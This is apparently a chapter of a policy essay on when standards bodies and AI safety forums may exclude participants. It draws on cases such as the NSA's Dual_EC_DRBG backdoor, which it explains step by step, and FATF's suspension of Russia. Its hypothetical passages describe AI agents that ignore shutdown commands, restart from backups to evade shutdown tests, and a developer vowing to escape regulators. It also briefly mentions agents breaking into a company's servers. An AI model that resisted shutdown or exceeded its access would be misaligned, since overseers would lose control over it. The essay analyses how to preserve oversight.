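Article 5.3 allows tobacco companies more contact with government than they and their supporters suggest when they object that people should have a voice in rules that affect them. A government can still meet a cigarette company when regulating it requires a meeting, and can consider comments the company submits in a public consultation. The guidelines mainly keep the company away from the people and committees that make the decision. A safety body could treat the company in the opening case the same way, reading its comments on a shutdown test but denying it a vote.

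They also argue that the companies know their products best. This argument is stronger for AI than for cigarettes, because outside laboratories can take a cigarette apart, while a committee studying an advanced model may learn very little without access that only the developer can grant. If exclusion makes the developer withdraw that access, the committee may protect its test from a hostile influence but be unable to run it on a useful model. Before excluding a developer, the committee should find out whether a regulator could require access or independent researchers could get it some other way.

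Some tobacco companies say their interests have changed because they now sell products that are less harmful than cigarettes. Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which announced in 2017 that it wanted to end smoking. The foundation's first president was Derek Yach, who had co-written the study of ISO's committee. WHO refused to work with the foundation because of its funding and urged governments to do the same.

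WHO gave little weight to the foundation's good declared aim because its funder was still selling cigarettes, which WHO thought was a better guide to the funder's interests. This precaution was reasonable, but it risked losing useful research from people who sincerely wanted smoking to end. An AI safety body that is this suspicious of friendly declarations can't consistently treat a hostile one as conclusive. It should compare either kind with what the developer sells, funds and builds.

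Another objection is that the phrase "working to further" the industry's interests is too broad. It can cover a lobbyist on a company's payroll, but a careless official might also apply it to an independent scientist who thinks vaping helps people stop smoking. A similar phrase in an AI body's rules could be misapplied in the same way. Rivals could say that anyone who publishes a model's weights furthers the interests of people who want unstoppable agents. The rule would be safer if it covered only people with a financial or contractual tie to the excluded developer, which the body could check, regardless of their views.

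Companies in other industries fear that a ban on tobacco will grow into a ban on anyone health officials dislike. WHO's 2016 framework is some reassurance, since it completely excludes only the tobacco and arms industries. But WHO's member states negotiated that list in a public organisation, and no cigarette company could win customers by having a competitor added to it. In an AI forum run by laboratories, the laboratories would be deciding whether to exclude their own rivals. Switzerland's parliament faced a related problem in 1936, when the government proposed a law that named only the Communist Party as dangerous to the state. Loewenstein, who wanted democracies to fight extremists, called this wholly unjustified discrimination. After public protests, the bill became a general ban on subversive movements, which would also apply to parties its drafters liked better.

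## Exclusion for sabotage and for national ties

WHO distrusted the cigarette companies mainly because of what they sold and what they had done. A safety body can likewise judge an AI developer by its conduct, even if the developer has never declared a hostile aim. Governments may also press the body to judge developers by nationality, which is easier to check than conduct but predicts behavior much less reliably.

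The best-documented case of suspected sabotage in technical standards involves the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other people's codes and helps design codes for Americans. The NSA never said it wanted weak standards, and the committees it worked with relied on its expertise.

### A random-number generator with a secret key

Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper can't guess. Computers use an algorithm called a generator to turn a small amount of true randomness into many such numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and repeatedly uses it to calculate an output and a new state. Some outputs travel openly across the internet, while others become secret keys. Anyone who can work out the state from a public output can predict every key that follows.

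The generator Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Elliptic curves have their own kind of multiplication, in which a computer can easily multiply a point by a number, but nobody can feasibly recover the number from the result. At each step the generator multiplies Q by its state to get the output, and P by its state to get the next state.

Whoever chose the points may have picked a secret number *d* and set P equal to *d* times Q. To illustrate with ordinary numbers, suppose *d* is 7 and Q is 3, so P is 21. If the state is 5, the output is 15 and the next state is 105. Someone who knows *d* can multiply it by the output to get 105, and can then predict everything the generator does. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find *d* by dividing 21 by 3. On an elliptic curve that division is infeasible, so only the person who chose the points would know *d*.

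The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, so an attacker has at most 65,536 possibilities to try, according to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015). Nobody outside the NSA knows *d* for the official points, and the NSA may not either. The three cryptographers and several colleagues therefore tested the attack by substituting points whose secret number they had chosen. Against one version of BSAFE, a software library sold by RSA Security, they recovered the state in under three seconds.

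The algorithm that reached three standards bodies came from the NSA, but apparently none of the documents published at the time named the agency as its source. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, how Q had been chosen. Johnson replied that the NSA had vetoed another way of generating it and that he was not allowed to discuss that method publicly. The other method would have made it much harder for anyone to know the secret number.

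ISO already had its own draft on random numbers, which didn't contain Dual_EC_DRBG. Of the 24 voting countries, 19 had approved that draft. The American delegation objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included the algorithm. ISO published a standard containing it in 2005, and NIST did the same in June 2006.

Some committee participants knew about the weakness by then. Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, had reported it to the ANSI group in 2005. Two participants from the company Certicom had also found it but apparently did not tell the group. NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but it advised them not to and refused government certification to software that used any but the official points.

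Shumow and Ferguson gave the public warning at a cryptography conference in August 2007. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, show how an attacker who knew the secret number could predict the generator's outputs. They also objected that the standard doesn't state how its authors derived Q. That November the security expert Bruce Schneier brought the problem to a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST wrote to him that it was keeping the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number or ever would.

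NIST was asking for proof that the NSA held the secret number. It would have needed that proof to accuse the agency of sabotage, but not to drop a slow algorithm with unexplained constants when the same document already included three alternatives.

In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. That month NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made it the default generator in BSAFE. NIST removed the algorithm from its draft recommendations in April 2014.

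Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. That is hard to reconcile with the agency paying a company to make the algorithm the default for its customers. The public evidence does not show that the NSA kept the secret number, but a committee that had all of that evidence would have had good reason to distrust the agency's next proposal.

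### Removing a person or rejecting a proposal

The first test of that distrust involved Kevin Igoe, an NSA employee and one of two co-chairs of the Crypto Forum Research Group. The group advises the IETF on cryptography and is part of the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's sister organisation for longer-term research. On 20 December 2013 a participant, Trevor Perrin, asked the IRTF to remove Igoe as co-chair.

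Three of Perrin's four reasons concerned Igoe's handling of Dragonfly, a proposed method for two computers to agree on a secret key. He said Igoe had given the only positive feedback on it, had suggested changes that would have weakened it, and had misreported the group's opinion to an IETF working group. The fourth was that Igoe worked for the NSA.

Supporters of the request disagreed about which reason mattered most. Gillmor (2013), in *Kevin M. Igoe should step down from CFRG Co-chair*, considered Dragonfly the least of the concerns and asked Igoe to disclose any NSA attempts to subvert the group's recommendations. Perrin put more weight on the technical mistakes. He allowed that inexperience as a chair might explain them, according to Help Net Security's *NSA employee will remain as co-chair on crypto standards group*, but wanted a replacement above suspicion.

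Lars Eggert, the IRTF's chair, refused the request on 5 January 2014. In *Response to the request to remove CFRG co-chair*, he accepted that the group had followed its process imperfectly, but thought the mistakes too minor to justify dismissal. On Igoe's employer, he wrote that co-chairs were "little more than group secretaries" with hardly more influence over technical work than anyone else. The group did all its business on public mailing lists and in open meetings, where any participant could challenge a suspicious suggestion.

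Eggert also asked how far a rule against NSA employees would extend. The IRTF could identify people who declared the affiliation, but not necessarily academics or consultants the agency paid, or people working for other countries' intelligence services. He conceded that the headlines about Igoe might discourage newcomers, but thought the group would also lose expertise if it excluded people for their affiliations.

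This argument is stronger against banning NSA employees from the group than against removing one as co-chair, which is all Perrin had asked for. People from intelligence agencies could still propose and criticise if they were barred from holding office, and if a chair is just a secretary, the group would lose very little by finding another one. One participant in *Requesting removal of CFRG co-chair* opposed Igoe's removal but suggested that new or replacement chairs might give the group some energy.

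Perrin (2014) asked the Internet Architecture Board, which appoints the IRTF's chair, to review the decision. The IAB (2014) upheld it on 23 January. It acknowledged that people's positions often match those of their employers, but cited the IRTF's rule that they take part as individuals. The rule gives an honest employee a fair hearing, but it doesn't protect the group from employees who say what their employer tells them to, so the group still has to examine their proposals.

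ISO had to make that kind of examination when the United States proposed two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, to its cryptography group in the autumn of 2014. Both are block ciphers, which scramble data in fixed-size chunks using a secret key, and the NSA designed them for devices with very little computing power. In the first round of comments, the United States and Russia supported including them, while Germany and Norway objected.

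Members of the NSA's design team became the editors of the ISO project, a job that includes answering other countries' comments and deciding how to change the draft. When many experts said they did not trust the ciphers, the editors replied that the group had already decided to include them. They also declined at first to explain the design, although designers normally publish the attacks they tried and their reasons for thinking the cipher secure.

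The NSA published an explanation in 2017, but it mostly cited outside researchers' results. Much of the argument concerned rounds, the repeated steps in which a cipher scrambles the data. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds and treat the remaining, unbroken rounds as a safety margin. The designers claimed a margin of more than 25 per cent for every version. Using the designers' figures, ISO experts calculated margins of no more than 18.2 per cent for Speck, and as little as 12.5 per cent for some versions of Simon. The NSA said the experts had misunderstood, and later halved one of the estimates the experts had used.

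The project needed consensus to advance, and ISO's rules allow a two-thirds majority to count as consensus when there is doubt. The three ballots of national bodies, leaving out abstentions, went as follows:

| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Second, later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Third, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

The second ballot narrowly passed the threshold, but the group decided that serious objections remained. In October 2017 the editors had refused to say whether the NSA knew of attacks that academics hadn't published. In a paper for the group, the NSA attested that it knew of no technique for exploiting either cipher. That did not settle whether it knew of attacks on shortened versions, which might be useless to a spy but still show the experts how thin the security margin was.

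In April 2018, after the third ballot, the group met in Wuhan. Eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The group said there was not enough confidence in the ciphers to make them a standard, but that it was not judging their quality. Neal Ziring of the NSA still called them "good block ciphers with solid security", according to Tech Monitor.

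Distrust of the NSA affected the outcome. Schneier (2017), in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms*, quotes a Reuters report that more than a dozen of the experts feared the agency might be able to crack the ciphers. But the experts responded to their distrust by asking for more proof, which the NSA could have supplied, and the agency's staff stayed on the national delegations. If the ciphers were sound, device makers lost two efficient options but still had others.

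A body needs much less evidence to reject a proposal than to remove the person who made it. Anyone who wants to add something to a standard should have to show that it works, so unanswered questions are enough to keep it out. Removing someone is an accusation, or looks like one, and the accuser should have to prove it. Removal may also achieve less than rejection, since the NSA could have sent another employee with the same cipher.

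The difference would help an AI committee that only half trusts a participant. Suppose a developer's engineer proposes 200 scenarios for a shutdown test and won't explain how the company picked them. The committee can reject the scenarios, or draw its own at random from a larger set, without deciding whether the engineer is dishonest. It can also bar participants from editing the section that contains their own company's proposal.

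Rejecting proposals protects a body only if its members have time to examine them and are willing to say no. The weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG was public for six years before NIST acted. Rejecting proposals does not protect a group that shares confidential warnings, because a participant can misuse a warning without proposing anything.

### Sea Shepherd and the whaling commission

In November 1986 activists from the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society sank two Icelandic whaling ships in Reykjavik harbour and smashed equipment at a whale-processing plant. Paul Watson, the society's founder, told reporters they had wanted to do as much economic damage to the industry as possible without hurting anyone. He put the cost at $5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Militants Damage Iceland Whale Processing Plants; Official Calls It Terrorism*.

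The International Whaling Commission, an intergovernmental regulator, revoked the society's observer status in response. Sea Shepherd (2011) acknowledges that the sinkings were the reason, and says the commission rejected each of Watson's requests for reinstatement.

The commission excluded Sea Shepherd for its methods rather than its aim. Sea Shepherd wanted commercial whaling to stop, but the commission had already adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect around that time, and other groups that opposed whaling continued to attend as observers.

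The commission also acted without a criminal conviction. Watson travelled to Iceland in 1988 to face prosecution, but the authorities held him for a day and deported him. *1986 Hvalur sinkings* records that Iceland never charged the two men who sank the ships, although both admitted responsibility. Most private bodies are unlikely to get evidence as good as a public admission like theirs.

Sea Shepherd had attacked companies that the commission regulates, whereas the NSA is suspected of damaging the standard itself. Sinking a ship leaves whale counts and rules intact, but such attacks make a body's work harder, because governments and companies won't want to discuss their operations in front of people who might use the information to plan the next attack. A safety forum would have the same reason to exclude a laboratory that deliberately broke into another member's servers, even if the laboratory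 said it was exposing unsafe practices.

To exclude a laboratory for sabotage, the forum would have to establish that the laboratory intended it. Watson's intent was clear because he took credit for the sinkings within days. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not count as sabotage, because the company hadn't sent them to do it.

### Huawei, Linux and the sanctions lists

Organisations that excluded participants over national ties mostly did so because their lawyers told them the law required it. In the United States, the main problem has been confusion between two government lists. Companies need a licence to send many kinds of goods, software and technology to firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) is much stricter and prohibits almost all dealings with the people and organisations on it.

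The US Commerce Department added the Chinese technology company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019 (IEEE, 2019). IEEE, which is based in the United States, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals. According to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*, IEEE explained on 29 May that the export rules barred Huawei employees from some activities not generally open to the public, and that it could face severe legal consequences for not complying.

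Chinese scientists objected strongly. The China Computer Federation said the next day that it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to SiliconIndia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. IEEE lifted the limits on 2 June because the Commerce Department had told it that the export controls did not cover its publishing work. The backlash probably made IEEE ask sooner, but the department's answer allowed it to reverse course.

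The US government also found that its export rules could harm American companies in standards work. Engineers explain technology to one another at standards meetings, so an American engineer who described a design with someone from Huawei in the room might have needed a licence. WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* quotes a complaint that companies sometimes did not know who would attend a meeting until they arrived.

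The government loosened the rules in stages. In May 2019 it issued a temporary licence for some work with Huawei on standards for 5G mobile networks, according to *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024). It widened this permission in 2020 and 2022. In July 2024 it entirely exempted certain technology and software released for standards work from the export rules, and Hogan Lovells' *BIS amends EAR to expand standards related activity exemptions* (2024) explains that this applies to every company on the Entity List.

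The Commerce Department said it wanted to keep export controls from impeding American participation and leadership (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). So the government decided that American companies would lose more by staying away from the meetings than by attending them with Huawei, without deciding that Huawei was harmless.

The 2024 exemption covers only work on a standard that the body has published or intends to publish, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024). An open committee writing a shutdown test should be able to meet that condition. A forum that circulates confidential warnings about weaknesses in models probably couldn't, so it might still need a licence before sending technical details to a listed developer.

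The stricter list affected Linux, the open-source operating system. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, removed 11 Russians from the file that names the maintainers of its kernel, the core of the system, citing only "various compliance requirements". Maintainers review other people's changes to their part of the code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told critics that the reason was obvious and that he would not reverse the decision, according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*.

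James Bottomley, another maintainer, later published the legal advice and apologised for how the project had handled the removals. Under that advice, people could no longer be maintainers if their employer was on the SDN list or owned by a company on it. heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* reports that those removed worked for such companies and concludes that the project had not acted out of general suspicion of Russians. When someone asked about Huawei, Bottomley said his own rule of thumb was that a company was not a problem if it was not on the SDN list.

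Unlike IEEE, the project faced a law that apparently did apply, so it did not reverse the removals. The maintainers could return if they documented that they had no ties to a sanctioned company, according to It's FOSS. They were removed because of their employers, whereas the Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia in 2023 over the state's own conduct in Ukraine. Linux lost experienced reviewers, and because its first announcement gave no explanation, a legal restriction looked like a purge based on nationality.

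NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, confused the lists again in March 2026 when it announced that it would reject papers from any institution under US sanctions. The rule covered many Chinese technology companies. NeurIPS reversed it the same week, on 27 March, and apologised for the error, as Baptista reported for Reuters. The corrected rule in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars only SDNs and those affiliated with them, because reviewing and publishing their papers would count as providing them a service.

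The quick correction didn't undo the damage. The China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation had withdrawn funding for scientists travelling to the conference and called for a boycott. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported resignations by senior researchers. In April, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found that the fallout had persisted. An AI standards body that made the same mistake could lose, perhaps permanently, the people who know Chinese models best.

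### Judging a Chinese developer

Sabotage of a body's own work is the best evidence that a participant threatens oversight, because the damage has already happened and can be examined. An attack on other members is somewhat weaker evidence, and a developer's nationality is weaker still. The NSA was an American agency working through American standards organisations, so a rule against foreigners would not have excluded it and might have excluded some of the people most willing to object. Norwegian and Dutch cryptographers were among the first to criticise Dual_EC_DRBG in public, and Norway and Germany opposed Simon and Speck from the start.

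Nationality can still matter, because governments can give orders to companies on their territory. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a forum may reasonably ask whether a Chinese member could be made to hand over confidential warnings. It should ask American members the same question. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models and later lifted the restriction, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. If a forum can't protect a warning from any member's government, it should omit details that would help an attacker, whoever receives the warning.

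A government blacklist is not a reliable substitute for evidence either. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reported that an official committee had approved adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and many other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but that the administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A forum that relied on the list would have accepted DeepSeek because of trade diplomacy, and might have expelled it if relations had worsened, even if DeepSeek had done nothing new.

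Companies can also appear on the list because of what they might do. In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, citing a significant risk that it was or could become involved in diverting advanced chips. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that the notice gave no details of any violation and that Alibaba denied any violation by the subsidiary. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an interest in presenting the decision as baseless. A government may reasonably restrict exports on suspicion, since it can't recover chips once they have been exported. But a standards committee can learn almost nothing from the subsidiary's listing about whether Alibaba's engineers would corrupt a test.

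The specific accusations against DeepSeek are more useful. A US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies, and Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had illicitly extracted capabilities from Claude. If a forum could confirm the second accusation, it would have good reason to withhold confidential details of how other members' models work from DeepSeek, as it would if the culprit were in California. Since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, someone independent should examine the records before the forum acts. Even confirmed copying would show that DeepSeek broke a rival's rules, not that it wanted to escape regulators.

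Official statements from either government add little. When the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI in October 2026, China's commerce ministry replied that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order concerned the government's own use of AI, and the reply was a general assurance about a whole industry, so a committee could not learn from either how a particular laboratory treats its testers.

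The committee should also find out why a developer has refused access before holding the refusal against it. In October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of AI models with at least two trillion parameters. Under such a rule, a Chinese laboratory might be willing to send its largest model to a foreign tester but unable to get its government's permission. The committee could still refuse to certify the model because it lacked the test results. But if the laboratory helped testers inside China examine the model and published what they found, it would be accepting more oversight than an American company that had promised to keep its models away from every regulator.

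## Limits on exclusion: evidence, procedure and proportion

A committee can misjudge a developer even after studying its conduct, and a committee of the developer's rivals may gain from misjudging it. An exclusion should therefore rest on criteria published beforehand, a specific aim or act, and evidence that the developer can challenge. People who don't compete with the developer should decide the case after giving it notice and a hearing, and different people should hear any appeal. The body should choose the mildest measure that prevents the harm and set a date to reconsider it.

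### Rules written before anyone applies

Publishing the criteria in advance stops members from tailoring a rule to exclude an applicant they dislike. EU law requires this of sports bodies that decide whether rivals may compete, as in the skating and *Superleague* cases. Suppose a forum asks only for "a proven commitment to AI safety and security" and rejects a careful laboratory for publishing its models' weights. The forum's criteria don't mention weights, so it should admit the laboratory. It could adopt a rule about weights later, but its founders would have to obey the rule too, and some of them may publish weights themselves.

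The criteria for exclusion should describe aims or acts, because people who accept oversight still disagree about regulation. *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026) sets a similar rule for the IETF's online discussions, under which nobody counts as disruptive solely for disagreeing with the group's rough consensus. If an AI forum copied the rule, a member could vote against every threshold and call each one foolish without losing its seat, but it could lose the seat for sending a doctored model to a trial of the forum's tests.

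### How often a screen is wrong

Suppose 1,000 developers apply to a body, and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are hostile, meaning they would use a seat to defeat oversight. The body screens applicants by a method that is right 90 per cent of the time for both hostile and honest developers. It flags 45 of the 50 hostile developers, but also 95 of the 950 honest ones. If the body excluded all 140, it would turn away about two honest developers for every hostile one.

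The result depends heavily on how often the method wrongly flags an honest developer:

| Method | Hostile developers flagged (of 50) | Honest developers flagged (of 950) | Share of flagged developers who are hostile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right 90% of the time for both groups | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Explicit declarations: finds 40% of the hostile, wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest | 20 | 4.75 | 81% |
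| Inferred motives: right 70% of the time for both groups | 35 | 285 | 11% |
| The 90% method, then an independent hearing that is also right 90% of the time | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |

All these figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Explicit declarations work well as grounds for exclusion because an honest developer almost never announces a plan to put its systems beyond the reach of every court. But 30 of the 50 hostile developers announce no such plan, so they are not excluded.

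Inferred motives are weak grounds for exclusion because honest developers also do many of the things that make rivals suspicious, such as refusing to sign a code or hiring lobbyists. Combining several of these signs strengthens the case less than it seems to, because they may share a source. If five laboratories distrust a sixth because of the same blog post, the committee has only one piece of evidence.

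A forum with a dozen members will never see enough applicants to find out how accurate its judgement is, and 90 per cent accuracy is a generous assumption for guesses about motive. Hostile developers may also make up less than 5 per cent of applicants. If they make up 1 per cent, a method that is 90 per cent accurate flags nine hostile developers and 99 honest ones out of 1,000 applicants, so only about 8 per cent of those flagged are hostile.

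In the earlier calculation with three options, exclusion was better than a weak restriction once the chance of abuse passed about 29 per cent. A suspicion of 32 per cent would just meet that test, but the calculation did not account for fairness to the 95 honest developers. A committee with no stronger evidence should treat this suspicion as a reason to ask more questions, or to withhold something dangerous while it asks them.

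### Who hears the case

In the last row of the table, a hearing cuts the number of honest developers excluded from 95 to fewer than ten and lets through only four or five more hostile ones. The hearing must bring in new evidence to do this, because a panel that just rereads the committee's file will mostly repeat the committee's mistakes. Bringing in new evidence usually means letting the developer see the case against it and reply.

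Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of illicitly extracting capabilities from Claude. If Anthropic asked a forum to exclude DeepSeek for this, DeepSeek should see the dates, the accounts and enough of the records to offer another explanation. If Anthropic feared that the records would reveal how it detects copying, an independent examiner could read them in confidence and give DeepSeek a summary. If even a summary would reveal too much, the forum should not exclude DeepSeek on the basis of that accusation.

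Rivals are often the first to notice misconduct, so they can bring a complaint and give evidence, but they shouldn't vote on the result. The certification body run by ten laboratories, for instance, could send such cases to a retired judge, an academic and an engineer from a testing laboratory. The laboratories would probably pay the panel, so they should fix its fees and terms in advance and give up the power to dismiss a member over a decision. Mondaq advises companies that plan to cooperate on AI safety to adopt safeguards on participation and governance and to assess whom the arrangement might exclude, and an outside panel would help with both.

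Whoever decides the case should not also hear the appeal. The IETF's steering group appoints moderators, but it may not choose its own members or those of the Internet Architecture Board, because those two bodies hear appeals. ANSI-accredited organisations must also offer an impartial appeal.

Advance notice would have helped the Russian maintainers whom the Linux project removed. The project could have told each of them that the problem was an employer on a US sanctions list. Anyone who had changed jobs could have shown this and stayed. The others would still have been removed, but they would have known the reason.

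### Measures short of exclusion

When a developer does pose a danger, a standards body or safety forum can usually do something milder than exclude it. These measures run roughly from the mildest to the most severe:

| Measure | A body that uses it | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | IETF, for patents | A participant steers a standard towards an employer's patent without others knowing | The participant can still push for it openly |
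| Recusal | IETF's working group on web encryption | A chair judges their own proposal | The chair's colleagues may go easy on it |
| No office | IETF, which can refuse someone as an editor | Control over wording and timetable | The participant still has a say in the decision and sees the drafts |
| No vote | CEN and CENELEC, for the British member on standards the Commission requests | A hostile vote tips the result | Persuasion and delay |
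| No sensitive documents | Financial Action Task Force, in part, by barring Russia from project teams | Leaks and misuse of unfinished work | Influence over everything else |
| Observer status | ISO, for national bodies that miss ballots | Members hold voting places but don't do the work | Observers still receive committee documents and can comment |
| Suspension | Financial Action Task Force, for Russia in 2023 | Nearly all abuse from inside, while it lasts | Use of whatever the member has already copied |

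The IETF requires participants to disclose any relevant patents they know of that they or their employers own. Farrel and Resnick (2012), in *Sanctions Available for Application to Violators of IETF IPR Policy*, list ten penalties for people who don't, starting with a private talk. In the middle of the list, a group's chairs can refuse to let the offender edit new documents. The harshest penalty was a year-long ban from posting to a mailing list. The IETF has since replaced that ban with the rules that Eggert and Lear edited. Farrel and Resnick also suggest factors to consider when choosing a penalty, including how late the disclosure came and "how speedy and humble was the individual's apology".

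The recusal in the table involved one of three chairs of the IETF's working group on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. She was an author of a draft the group was considering adopting, so the other two chairs decided whether the group had reached consensus on it, according to Bernstein (2025) in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*. Bernstein argues that they decided wrongly. They presumably worked with her every week, and recusal works better when the people who take over don't depend on the person who stepped aside.

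A body can also withhold office from members without accusing them of wrongdoing. ISO has three classes of membership, and the two cheaper ones let a country help develop standards but not govern the organisation, according to a table published by ISO. A forum could likewise give every new member a seat but no office for the first two years. The company in the opening case would then start on the same terms as a well-liked laboratory.

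ISO's rule for demoting national bodies that miss votes is nearly automatic. According to *ISO training on members voting responsibilities short video*, from the Cypriot standards organisation CYS, a national body becomes an observer in a committee for a fixed term of one year if it misses a single ballot on a draft or existing standard, or more than a fifth of the committee's internal ballots. ISO doesn't have to determine why the body missed a vote. But CYS warns that working groups can lose experts this way, and those experts may have done nothing wrong.

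The order in the table is only approximate. A company that wants to weaken a published standard would miss its vote more than its access to confidential papers, but one that wants to learn how other laboratories' agents escaped their controls would readily give up its vote. The committee should identify the abuse it fears and choose the mildest measure that stops it. For the company in the opening case, the committee could withhold the hidden questions and the vote on shutdown tests, but let the translation engineers keep a full seat in their own group.

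### Russia and the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, tightened its measures against Russia in three steps. In June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, FATF barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles and from decisions on standards, peer reviews, governance and membership. It also stopped Russia from sending experts to review other countries. In October, FATF (2022) removed Russia from project teams and stopped it from attending regional bodies' meetings as a FATF member. On 24 February 2023, FATF suspended Russia's membership.

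FATF had never suspended a member before Russia. Russia lost access to meetings and members' documents and could no longer contribute to FATF's other work. However, Debevoise's *FATF Suspends the Russian Federation's Membership* (2023) notes that Russia may still take part in the process that decides whether it has fixed the weaknesses in its own controls. That exception is sensible, because FATF can't judge those controls fairly without hearing from the country that runs them.

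While suspended from FATF, Russia "remains accountable for its obligation to implement the FATF Standards" and must keep paying its dues, according to FATF (2023). It also kept its rights in the Eurasian Group, a regional body that does similar work. In June 2024 Russia's financial intelligence agency was still citing the country's presidency of that group, according to Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024).

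Russia's obligations under FATF's standards could continue after its suspension because they didn't depend on membership. More than 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to those standards, but FATF had only 39 members when it suspended Russia. At many AI forums, by contrast, a developer takes on its duties by joining. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled a company, the forum's published criteria would not oblige that company to keep publishing its safety guidelines.

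If an excluded member still has duties, someone also needs to enforce them. FATF puts pressure on countries through a grey list, for those under increased monitoring, and a black list, for those with the most serious weaknesses. Ukraine wanted Russia blacklisted, but FATF left it off the list in October 2024 (O'Donoghue, *Russia avoids FATF's 'blacklist' despite Ukraine pressure*). At the end of October 2026, Russia was still suspended and on neither list, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru (*FATF*). The Russian agency has said the suspension imposes no obligations or restrictions on financial institutions (Interfax, *Russia's status in FATF remains unchanged, membership still suspended*).

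FATF's reasons for suspending Russia would be too broad for a private forum to copy. It acted mainly over the war, which it said ran counter to its core principles on the safety and integrity of the financial system and violated members' commitment to mutual respect. Governments can make that sort of judgement about another government, but if ten laboratories could remove a competitor for a lack of mutual respect, they could remove almost anyone.

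It is also unclear what Russia would have to do to return. FATF's 2023 statement doesn't list the conditions, although ending the war is presumably the main one. FATF committed to considering at every plenary meeting whether to lift or change the restrictions. After both the February and June 2026 meetings, it reported only that the suspension "continues to stand" (FATF, 2026).

FATF's grey list is a better model. A country on the list agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and comes off after it completes the plan and inspectors visit. Algeria and Namibia left the list this way in June 2026. Bulgaria, which had been on it since October 2023, followed in October, along with Monaco, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

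A committee could give the company in the opening case a similar plan. The company would have to publicly withdraw its promise to escape regulators, add a working shutdown control to its agents and let an outside laboratory test the control. If it had done all three by the six-month review, the committee would restore its access. If it had only apologised, the committee could extend the restriction and explain what was missing.

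### Duties and comments after exclusion

A developer that wants to escape oversight would welcome an expulsion that also released it from the rules. Suppose a forum's members have promised to fix serious faults within 60 days, and an evaluator finds that one member's agents ignore shutdown commands. If expulsion ended the promise, the member could provoke its own expulsion and leave the fault unfixed.

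A forum can put a developer's promise to fix its agents in a separate agreement, so that the promise outlasts membership. The duty of confidentiality should also continue, because a developer that leaves still knows other laboratories' weaknesses. A forum has few ways to force a former member to fix its agents. It could sue over the agreement, or tell customers and regulators that the fault remains. Where law or customers require a standard, the excluded developer should face the same tests as everyone else, on the same terms.

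The developer should also keep the right to comment on drafts, because it may have to meet the finished standard and sometimes knows things the committee doesn't. For example, a draft shutdown test might stop timing when an agent's main process ends. The developer's engineers could point out that agents like theirs restart from a backup a few minutes later. The correction would be useful even if the developer hoped to discredit the test, and the committee could check it in an afternoon.

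The committee should answer substantive points in writing, but it doesn't have to accept them. In June 2026 FATF approved a consultation, open to anyone with an interest, on guidance about cross-border payments. A Russian bank could presumably respond, even though Russia's officials can't attend the meeting that adopts the text.

### When there is no time for a hearing

A hearing may take weeks, but a member can copy a confidential report in seconds. The information that Frontier Model Forum members share includes ways to bypass a model's safeguards and corrupt its training data. If a member's chief executive announced that the company would use this information to build agents nobody could stop, the other members could hardly be expected to keep sending it until a panel met.

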